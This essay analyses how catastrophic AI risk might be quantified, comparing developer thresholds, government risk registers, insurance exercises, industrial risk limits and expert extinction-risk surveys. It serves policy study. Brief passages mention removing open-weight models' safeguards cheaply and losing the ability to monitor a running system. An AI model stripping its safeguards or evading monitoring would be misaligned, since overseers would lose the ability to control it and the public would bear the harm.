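Other developers use similar tests. The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) also include a credible pathway, large scale, and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible.

The last criterion excludes catastrophic harms that unfold gradually or are partly repairable, which Meta acknowledges and leaves to its other safety processes. If officials handed more and more of their decisions to software over 20 years, until nobody could run a ministry without it, the result might be worse than a terrorist attack, but it would not meet the criterion. Treating slow harms separately may be reasonable, since a government has time to see them coming and respond. But that works only if another process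 catches them, and people may come to depend on a system long before they agree that it is harming them.

The plausibility criterion excludes any scenario that nobody knows how to simulate, however bad it would be. Meta admits in a footnote that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario. It also treats loss of control differently, saying that many of the possible harms may not be reasonably foreseeable. It lists failures of control, such as losing the ability to monitor a system while it runs, and assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow, rather than tracing a path to a particular harm. This is a sensible precaution, but the standard is lower than for a biological weapon, where Meta wants a full pathway to the harm.

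### Worst cases that governments plan for

The British government publishes a National Risk Register of emergencies that the government and others should prepare for. Each entry is based on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the emergency after officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. Officials score the scenario's likelihood and impact from one to five. For a pandemic, the 2023 edition assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 840,000 people would die. In the register, officials don't ask hospitals to plan for a pandemic that kills half the population, though one is conceivable.

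This gives planners a fixed target and stops them adding ever more improbable details. It also excludes the extreme outcomes that concerned Weitzman, and it depends on officials' judgement of what is "highly unlikely". Officials have not had to make that judgement for AI in the register, because the 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running challenge, and gave it no worst-case scenario of its own.

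The official inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19 found a further weakness in the government's reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. In 2024 it recommended that the government stop relying on them, assess a wider range, and consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences. Governments could easily make the same mistake with AI. An official who receives only a scenario in which an engineered virus is already spreading will think about hospital beds, but a rule for AI developers would have to work months earlier.

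The United States commissioned a broader survey through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which required the Department of Homeland Security to assess events that could significantly set back human civilisation worldwide. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, published the assessment in 2024. It covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Supervolcanoes were included, although eruptions are very unlikely, because one could cause harm on that scale. An attack that killed 50 people would be far too small to qualify.

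RAND concluded that AI could amplify other catastrophic risks, including pandemics and nuclear war. That makes the risks hard to rank. If a model helps someone create a pathogen, an analyst could count the deaths under pandemics, under AI, or by mistake under both.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people assume that a plan has failed and work out how that happened. In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center released one about a major terrorist attack carried out with AI's help. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, said in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the team chose one of the more dramatic ways AI risk could become real and worked through probable versions of it. They hoped to help prevent the attack or, failing that, to improve the debate afterwards so that there would not be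 a second or third.

Their main prediction is that in the worst incidents, attackers will use either a closed model whose developer has neglected safeguards or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious users, and Casper thinks these measures work well in combination. Removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and he says a search of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, turns up 15,000 that users have already altered in this way. Open models trail the best closed ones by about six months. If that gap holds, good safeguards on a closed model give defenders that long to prepare before an open model can do the same things.

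The study's threshold for a major attack, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, comes from existing AI laws. This makes the findings easy for legislators to apply, but the study can't serve as independent evidence for the threshold. Terrorists have also exceeded the threshold many times without AI. For example, the 2004 bombings of Madrid's commuter trains killed more than 190 people. An attack of that size involving a chatbot would meet the threshold even if the chatbot had made no difference.

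A pre-mortem assumes that the attack happens, so it can't show how likely the attack is. Casper thinks the risk is credible within a year or two, if not already, and is more uncertain about biological and chemical attacks than about cyberattacks. Researchers who study terrorism give reasons to expect slower change. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of attacks in the last decade, and groups are reluctant to spend scarce resources on methods that might fail. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) and *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* both find only limited evidence that AI has made terrorists more effective.

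Some newer evidence is more worrying. In interviews for Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, described using leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. According to the article, these uses have not yet produced a mass-casualty attack. Broekaret and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but makes the more likely ones only moderately worse. If they are right, a record of mostly small incidents would be weak evidence about the worst cases.

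### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Daniel Carpenter, who studies regulation at Harvard, wants insurers to estimate the cost of AI disasters as they already do for terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme in which the federal government shares insurers' largest terrorism losses. Every year the Treasury sends insurers a detailed description of an invented attack and asks what it would cost them.

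*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes this year's modelled attack, in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane, full of fuel, over several data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies exact coordinates and the kinds of buildings affected, and insurers calculate their total losses and how much the government would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. Another modelled attack, on nuclear power plants, produced losses of more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

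Carpenter proposes running a similar exercise with AI catastrophes. Writing a scenario in this much detail makes people think about how to prevent it. Insurers also have the actuaries and habits needed to estimate losses, which most war games lack.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. Estimates based only on past events miss most of the risk. In the paper's approach, scenario writers therefore describe possible new events, and underwriters, working independently, estimate how often each might happen and how much it would cost. In the simplest version of the model, the expected yearly loss from a scenario is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. As an invented example, if a grid failure costing $10 billion would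 happen once in 100 years and a pandemic costing $200 billion once in 500 years, the expected losses would be $100 million and $400 million a year. An insurer who relied only on past cases, and had none, would estimate both at zero.

The Treasury's exercise provides only half of that calculation, because it estimates what an attack would cost but not how often one would happen. Carpenter and his co-authors think underwriting would calm excessive fears by playing down the least plausible catastrophes, but an insurer that estimates only the damage has no reason to call a scenario implausible. An AI version would also need to estimate frequency, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers lack data on both the frequency and the severity of AI losses.

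Insurers also count only the losses their policies cover. That works reasonably well for a cyberattack on a cloud provider, but a government can learn very little from it about the harm of human extinction. The proposal still seems worth trying despite this limitation, mainly for disasters that would leave most of the economy intact.

### A worked risk model

Simple arithmetic can be used to estimate a model's marginal risk, the danger it adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year attempt a mass-casualty attack and that 1% of attempts succeed when the attackers have only books, search engines and their own skill. That gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. If a new model raises the success rate to 2%, there are 0.2 a year, or one every five years, so the marginal risk is 0.1 successful attacks a year. If attacks happen independently of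 one another, the chance of at least one successful attack in a decade rises from 63% to 86%.

A change to one assumption can alter the answer a great deal:

| Assumption changed | Attacks a year without the model | Attacks a year with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Attackers already have a rival model that gives a 1.8% success rate | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| The new model also encourages five more groups to try | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
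| Only one group a year attempts this kind of attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The success rate without help is 0.1%, and the model doubles it | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The number of attempted attacks matters as much as their success rate, and laboratory tests of a model don't measure that number. AI might increase it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that easier planning affects how many people try as well as how many succeed. But if most groups keep using guns and bombs, the number attempting anything more ambitious could stay very low.

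The estimated risk also depends on the starting success rate. A trial might show that volunteers with the model complete twice as many tasks as volunteers without it. If there are ten attempted attacks a year, doubling a 1% success rate adds 0.1 successful attacks a year, while doubling a 0.1% rate adds 0.01. The trial can measure the doubling on its own tasks, but somebody still has to guess how often real attackers succeed.

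Counting attacks also hides how much they differ in size. Suppose that out of every 100 successful attacks, 99 kill 60 people each and one kills 100,000. The average is then about 1,060 deaths, so a marginal risk of 0.1 attacks a year means about 106 expected deaths a year, compared with about six if the largest attack is left out. Nearly all of the expected harm comes from the kind of attack analysts know least about, and a modest change in its assumed probability would outweigh any improvement in the other estimates.

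### Choosing the baseline

When attackers already have a rival model, the new model's marginal risk falls from 0.1 to 0.02, although the model is exactly as dangerous as before. Small marginal risks can add up over time. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model raises attackers' success rate by a tenth of a percentage point over the one before. Each company can truthfully say that it has added only 0.01 attacks a year, but together they have doubled the yearly number of attacks.

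Under its first framework, Meta (2025) asked whether attackers could already cause the outcome with "existing tools and resources", which could include a competitor's model. In the 2026 version, Meta instead measures risk against a world without general-purpose AI, so a competitor's release no longer makes Meta's own model look safer.

The right baseline depends on the decision. An official who can block only one release needs to know what blocking it would achieve, which may be very little if an equally capable model is already available. A legislature deciding whether to regulate the whole industry should use a baseline without AI, because its rule would also apply to competitors. The exception is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, which belongs in the baseline because no new law can take it back. Companies that oppose regulation have an interest in using all existing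 models as the baseline for the legislature's decision too.

Open-weight models also need a different estimate of the success rate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that analysts should assess what a well-resourced group could make the model do with further training, which may be much more than the released version can do. If the model in the example gave a 2% success rate as released but 3% after further training, its marginal risk would be 0.2 attacks a year instead of 0.1. Under this approach, an open model can cross a danger threshold even if its released version is weaker than a closed model that stays below the threshold.

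### Dependent steps, adaptive attackers and missing records

Risk modellers borrowed many of these methods from the nuclear industry. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. This approach works when engineers can say in advance how the parts might fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explain why AI is harder to assess this way.

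In the worked example, the 1% success rate might combine two steps, making a weapon and delivering it undetected, each with a 10% chance. Multiplying them gives 1%, but only if success at the first step doesn't change the chance of success at the second. A group that managed to make the weapon is probably more capable than most, and might have a 50% chance of delivering it. The overall rate would then be 5%, and ten attempts a year would produce an attack every two years on average instead of every ten. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Correcting this takes a lot of information, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related and a model with ten inputs has 45.

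One way to handle such links is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. In its standard form it can't contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modeling people who respond to each other. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 90% of attackers from getting help from its model. In a fixed calculation, successful attacks fall from 0.2 a year to 0.11. If every attacker the safeguards stop switches to an open model that gives a 1.8% success rate, the number falls only to about 0.18. Defenders adapt too, and may use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses first, so a fixed calculation can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

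Modellers also have very little data to check their results against. Public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved in an attack, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. As more people use AI for ordinary work, researchers will find it harder to learn how well attackers would have done without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that controlled studies with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to measure the difference AI makes. They still think building a model is worthwhile even before anyone trusts the numbers, because it makes people state their assumptions and shows which step most limits an attacker.

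Settling the matter by counting attacks would take a very long time. The chance of a decade with no attacks is 37% if the true rate is 0.1 a year and 14% if it is 0.2. A decade without attacks would therefore be only modest evidence for the lower rate, and by then developers would have replaced the AI model in question many times.

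## Numerical limits on acceptable risk

A risk model may estimate that an AI system adds 0.1 successful attacks a year, but someone must still decide whether that is too many. The casualty figures in American AI laws aren't enough to decide this, because the laws attach no probabilities to them. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft have used probability limits for decades, and several researchers want something similar for AI.

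### The British limit for an accident that kills 50

The numerical limit closest to the American statutes comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers from work in Great Britain, including the danger that a chemical plant poses to people living nearby. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if analysts estimate its frequency at more than one in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single "major industrial activity", such as a chemical works, a pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

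HSE based its criteria on Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. The limit therefore comes from a political decision about one place. HSE warned that its criteria might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI model that strangers can use from anywhere differs from the Canvey Island installations at least as much as those dangers do.

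HSE also limits the risk to any one person. It considers a yearly chance of death above one in 1,000 unacceptable for almost any group of workers, and one above one in 10,000 unacceptable for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE would rule out an activity that exceeds these limits whatever its benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it. It treats a yearly chance below one in a million as broadly acceptable. HSE still relies on this framework and says that its principles have not changed.

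HSE treats the numbers as guidelines that are not automatically binding, and says the limits on individual risk rarely decide a case because most industries keep risk well below them. Public concern can also lead to strict rules that the numbers alone would not justify. The government began to license adventure centres after four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, although the past death rate was low and the government normally reserves licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear installations.

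HSE is stricter about proposed developments than existing ones. It advises against most new housing near a hazardous plant if a resident's yearly chance of death would exceed ten in a million, a tenth of its general limit for the public. Refusing permission costs relatively little, while making an existing site safer can cost a great deal. The same reasoning would support a lower risk limit for an unreleased AI model than for one already in use, but only if delaying release sacrifices little, which people who expect large benefits from AI deny.

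### As low as reasonably practicable

Between the intolerable and the broadly acceptable is a wide band of risks that people tolerate in return for benefits. A company whose risk falls in this band is under the limit but must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which inspectors of major chemical sites used until HSE withdrew it, reduces this to two questions for the operator: what more could I do to reduce the risk, and why have I not done it? The operator can reject a measure as too expensive only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

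Suppose a new valve would prevent, on average, a tenth of a death over its lifetime. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the valve's benefit is worth £165,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the company to buy the valve at any price up to that amount. Under ALARP, the company may have to pay a multiple of that amount, and the multiple rises as the site's risk gets closer to the intolerable limit. The guidance mentions ten as a suggested maximum, which would require the company to buy the valve at any price up to £1.65 million.

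With a factor of ten, the $10 billion rule against an AI disaster that kills a million people would break even at a yearly probability of about one in 13,000 instead of one in 1,300.

Another advantage of ALARP is that officials can apply much of it without a reliable probability. HSE expects companies to follow recognised good practice whatever the estimated risk, and only then asks whether they should do more. An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer why it doesn't use a safeguard that its rivals use. This approach works less well for new hazards, for which HSE accepts that good practice may not exist yet. Comparing companies with their rivals would also miss a precaution that they all neglect.

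### Plotting frequency against deaths

A limit of one in 5,000 applies to accidents that kill at least 50 people. To judge accidents of other sizes, analysts draw an F–N curve, which shows how often accidents kill *N* or more people, for each number *N*.

A hypothetical chemical site has three possible accidents. A fire that kills five people happens once in 1,000 years, an explosion that kills 60 once in 10,000 years, and a gas cloud that kills 500 once in 25,000 years. The yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 500 people is 0.00004. The chance of one that kills at least 50 includes both the explosion and the gas cloud, so it is 0.00014, or about one in 7,100. Adding the fire gives 0.00114 for at least five deaths. A graph of these chances against the number of deaths is a line that descends in steps from left to right.

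The site meets the British limit at 50 deaths. Whether it meets the limit at 500 depends on how the limit changes with the number of deaths, which the 2001 document does not state. Under the withdrawn guidance for inspectors, the limit fell in inverse proportion (a straight line with a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales), so an accident with ten times the deaths had to be ten times less likely. At 500 deaths the limit would then be one in 50,000 a year, and the site, at one in 25,000, would fail.

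If *a* is the steepness of the line, the limit for *N* deaths is (1/5,000) × (50/*N*)^*a* per year. When *a* is 1, this simplifies to 0.01/*N*, so the limit for a million deaths is one in 100 million per year.

Other values of *a* give very different limits:

| Steepness (*a*) | Limit for 1,000 deaths | Limit for 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same limit for all accidents above 50 deaths) | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
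| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1.2 | about 1 in 180,000 | about 1 in 725 million |
| 2 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

With a steepness of 1, multiplying the deaths by the limit always gives 0.01 expected deaths a year, so a very large disaster gets no extra weight. People who think it should get extra weight, because of the damage to the society that survives, will want a steeper line. Others may reply that the money spent on meeting a steeper line could have prevented more deaths in ordinary accidents. Moving from a steepness of 1 to 2 makes the limit for a million deaths 20,000 times stricter, and no record of past accidents could show which value is right.

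Official bodies have also disagreed about whether to give large accidents extra weight. In 1980, the committee that advises the US nuclear regulator on reactor safety proposed giving extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths, using a coefficient of 1.2. If that coefficient is an exponent, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. HSE's inspectors, by contrast, preferred the unweighted expected number of deaths in their guidance, and noted that recent research had questioned extra weighting for large accidents.

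Extending the line to the death of all 8 billion people, with a steepness of 1, gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year. Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI, about 0.1% a year if spread evenly over the century, is hundreds of millions of times higher. Anyone who takes his estimate even slightly seriously must conclude either that AI development is far beyond tolerable or that a limit drawn from Canvey Island means nothing at this scale. The line was never drawn for such a case, and HSE itself held that some consequences may be "too extreme, however small the likelihood", which amounts to giving up on a line altogether.

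### Reactors and aircraft

The most quoted number in American nuclear regulation is a one in 10,000 yearly chance of severe damage to a reactor's core, but it is not a full safety goal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy on safety goals in 1986 that set no figure for core damage, as NRC staff (1997) recorded. The advisory committee proposed one in 10,000 as a subsidiary objective in 1987. In 2000 the commissioners declined to make preventing severe core damage a full safety goal. The safety goals themselves guide general policy rather than decisions on particular licences.

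The main goals concern people's health. For instance, someone living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other accidents. But whether a damaged core kills anyone depends on the containment building, the wind and how quickly people leave. Engineers can calculate the chance of core damage more directly, from the chances that pumps, valves and power supplies will fail, so in practice they often use it in place of the risk of death.

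A capability threshold for an AI model serves a similar purpose, since it marks a point that testers can observe on the way to harm. The nuclear industry can check that its subsidiary objectives are strict enough. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reports that recent studies of severe accidents found significant margins between the health goals and these objectives. Nobody can yet check an AI threshold this way, because that would require a trusted estimate of how much harm follows once a model reaches it.

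Aviation regulators started from accident records when they set the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, failures of aircraft systems had caused about four serious accidents in every 10 million flight-hours. Regulators set a target of fewer than one in the same number of hours. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the target among them, which gives one in a billion per flight-hour for each.

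These numbers look tiny because they apply to a single hour. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year and just met the overall target would have five such accidents annually. Any limit for AI would also need a unit. If a chatbot held a billion conversations a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per conversation would mean about one disaster a day. The British limit applies to a whole site, so the nearest equivalent might be everything one company runs. But if 50 models were each allowed a one-in-5,000 chance of disaster a year, their combined chance would be about 1%.

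Aviation regulators don't require a numerical probability when nobody can determine one. The Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts some emergency exits and emergency lighting from the general rule on failure probabilities, because so many different things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine how likely each one is. The agency instead requires specific design features or reliability tests. If one of the most quantitative safety regimes does this for emergency lighting, an AI regulator can reasonably require particular safeguards before anyone has a credible estimate of the probability of misuse.

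### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold for AI: the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. For now they would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, but they think risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part if estimates of risk improve.

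Larch, the invented model from the opening section, shows how to convert a risk limit into a capability threshold. Its risk limit was 1 in 5,000 a year. The company estimated a 1 in 50 chance of an attempted attack and a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the safeguards, which multiply to 1 in 500. To stay within the risk limit, Larch's help can turn a failed attack into a successful one at most 1 time in 10. The company's estimate of 1 in 20 is below that capability threshold. For the sceptic who thinks the safeguards fail half the time, the combined chance of the first two steps rises to 1 in 100, so the threshold drops to 1 in 50 and the 1 in 20 estimate exceeds it.

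The conversion is simple, but it makes the capability threshold depend on the safeguards and on the number of would-be attackers. If either changes, the threshold should change too, even though the model is the same. A company that has not revisited its threshold in two years is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that neither has changed.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have gone further and recommended particular thresholds. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, summarise their white paper, which looks for the points at which a risk would be intolerable unless someone adequately reduced it. It covers eight categories:

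- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

The Berkeley group would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds now than wait for better data, and it wants margins of safety to allow for the uncertainty. If an estimate could plausibly be ten times too low, for example, a regulator with a limit of one in 5,000 might act once the estimate reaches one in 50,000. This is sensible, but the size of the margin depends on a judgment of how wrong the estimate could be. Someone who thinks it could be 1,000 times too low would need a limit that almost no useful model could meet.

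Only some of the eight categories can be plotted on a graph of deaths. One could in principle count the victims of a chemical attack, but neither a death count nor a dollar figure measures the harm from discrimination well. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds don't suit such harms either, because tests of what a model can do may not reveal them. A single numerical scale for all AI risks would probably lead officials to neglect the harms it can't measure.

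Newman and colleagues also object to who sets the thresholds. In 2025 Google reported that a version of its Gemini model had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and they found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to determine the threshold and whether the model had crossed it. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set and check the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues would leave the limits on risk to regulators. Canvey Island offers some support for this, since engineers estimated the danger but ministers, who answered to Parliament, decided that people should live with it.

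### Can the industrial numbers work for AI?

In 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute put this question to a group that included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies and the European Union's AI Office. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had recently run an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds. Participants saw two main difficulties in copying the older industries. Frontier models are new and keep changing, with few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, so there is no fixed list of what could go wrong.

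Others at the summit answered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The historical record mostly supports them. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the British engineer F. R. Farmer suggested a numerical criterion for reactors in 1967, and American regulatory staff suggested one in a million per reactor-year for serious accidents in 1973. No method for calculating a reactor's overall risk existed until 1975. In 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the advisory committee recommended numerical goals. It admitted that decisions would often rest mainly on engineering judgement, but thought the numbers would give that judgement a yardstick.

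The NRC did not adopt its policy until more than a decade after the 1975 study, when it had a method for estimating risk and the beginnings of an operating record. A pump fails at roughly the same rate in one reactor as in another, so engineers can combine data from different reactors. In estimating that rate, they also don't have to account for an attacker who may study the safety analysis and find a way around it.

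Checking a limit from experience alone takes a very long time. If a type of site has never had a serious accident, a regulator needs about 15,000 years of operation to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 5,000 a year. A thousand similar sites would accumulate that in 15 years. For a limit of one in 100 million a year, the regulator would need about 300 million years of operation. AI companies replace their models within months, so each model has little time to build up such a record.

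Tests can't show whether a model meets a limit as strict as Britain's either. In the earlier example, attackers without AI succeeded 0.1 times a year. An increase of one in 5,000 a year is 0.2% of that, and no trial with volunteers could detect so small a difference in their success. A model that doubled the rate would add 500 times the British limit. A regulator who adopted the limit for this kind of risk would have to either reject every model that nobody could show to be safe or accept models based on guesses. I think one in 5,000 can't yet serve as a pass mark for misuse of AI.

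A numerical limit can still help people find out why they disagree. A capability threshold leaves out who the attackers are, and Ziosi and colleagues note that this makes it hard to justify any particular level of safeguards. Two people can agree that Larch "gives a novice substantial help" and disagree about whether to release it, without finding out why. If they have to say whether the risk is above one in 5,000, they soon discover that they disagree only about how often the safeguards fail, which a tester can investigate.

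People at the OECD's session warned that putting a probability on a threshold can hide how far it rests on value judgements. A company that wants to release a model can also adjust its guesses until the product falls below the limit. If it halves each of three estimates that are multiplied together, the calculated risk falls to an eighth, though no single change looks outrageous. A risk limit therefore helps outsiders only if the company publishes the separate estimates and its reasons for them, as well as the final number.

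British officials once had a similar argument about nuclear power. HSE recalled that many experts had thought the risks too uncertain to quantify and too difficult for the public to understand, while others thought that discussing them would only provoke objections. HSE published its account anyway because it believed people should have accurate information about major industrial risks. Estimates for AI would be much rougher. But if a developer says only that its model is below a capability threshold, the public has to guess how many attackers the developer expects and how often it thinks they will succeed.

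## Forecasts by experts and opinion surveys

A limit on risk is useful only if there is an estimate to compare with it. The largest AI disasters have no precedents, and risk models rely on guessed inputs, so most of the figures in public debate come from asking people what they think. Their answers range from far below 1% to 25% or more, partly because they disagree and partly because they were answering different questions.

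### Specialists and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces the results of a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Participants were either specialists in AI and other possible causes of extinction or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They wrote out their reasons and spent months trying to persuade one another. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This encourages care, but it rewards agreement, which may not be the same as accuracy.

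The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median forecast among the 29 AI specialists was a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Among the 88 superforecasters, the median was 0.38%.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who publish on AI. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to this wording in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The question has no deadline and covers futures in which everyone survives but people no longer control what happens to them, so the 5%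 and the tournament's 3% are not estimates of the same risk.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper reporting the survey, also includes a broader question about the chance of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes. The median answer was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

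AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the median answer to the same question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* adds that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. The doubling of the median may overstate the change in opinion. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents move up one step. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

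The results also depend on who was invited and who replied. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 10% replied. Portfolio reports that, across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. That is about 760 people, or less than 4% of those invited. The others presumably would not all have answered zero, but people who worry about AI may be more likely to fill in a survey about it. On the other hand, staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

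Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it. The surveys' leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the method look less robust than it is. The mean across all three versions of the 2024 question was 18.2%, almost the same as the 18.3% for the general version, so that version's wording doesn't seem to explain the result, though all three versions mention extinction. When other researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about something that is already happening.

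Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. This is poor corroboration of the published polls, because the models had probably seen them in training and referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

Individual estimates get more attention than any of these surveys. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal view and concerned future systems. The summary above Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed his "within the next decade" to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. People who work on AI risk also tend to give high numbers. In February 2026, 59 people due to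 attend a summit for leaders in that field gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about an outcome also used in the tournament, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. This time the forecasters answered it for two futures, a slow one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

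| Median forecast of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are close to the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts when they assume slow AI progress, and close to the specialists' 2022 forecasts when they assume rapid progress. The people and questions differ, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that much of the earlier disagreement about danger was about how fast AI would improve.

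The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Both groups saw a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031.

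Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They put deliberate use of AI as a weapon in a lower tier, alongside transport accidents. The forecasts seem to support the American bills, which also start at 50 casualties, but the 62% is not the chance of the bioweapon attack that a capability threshold is meant to prevent.

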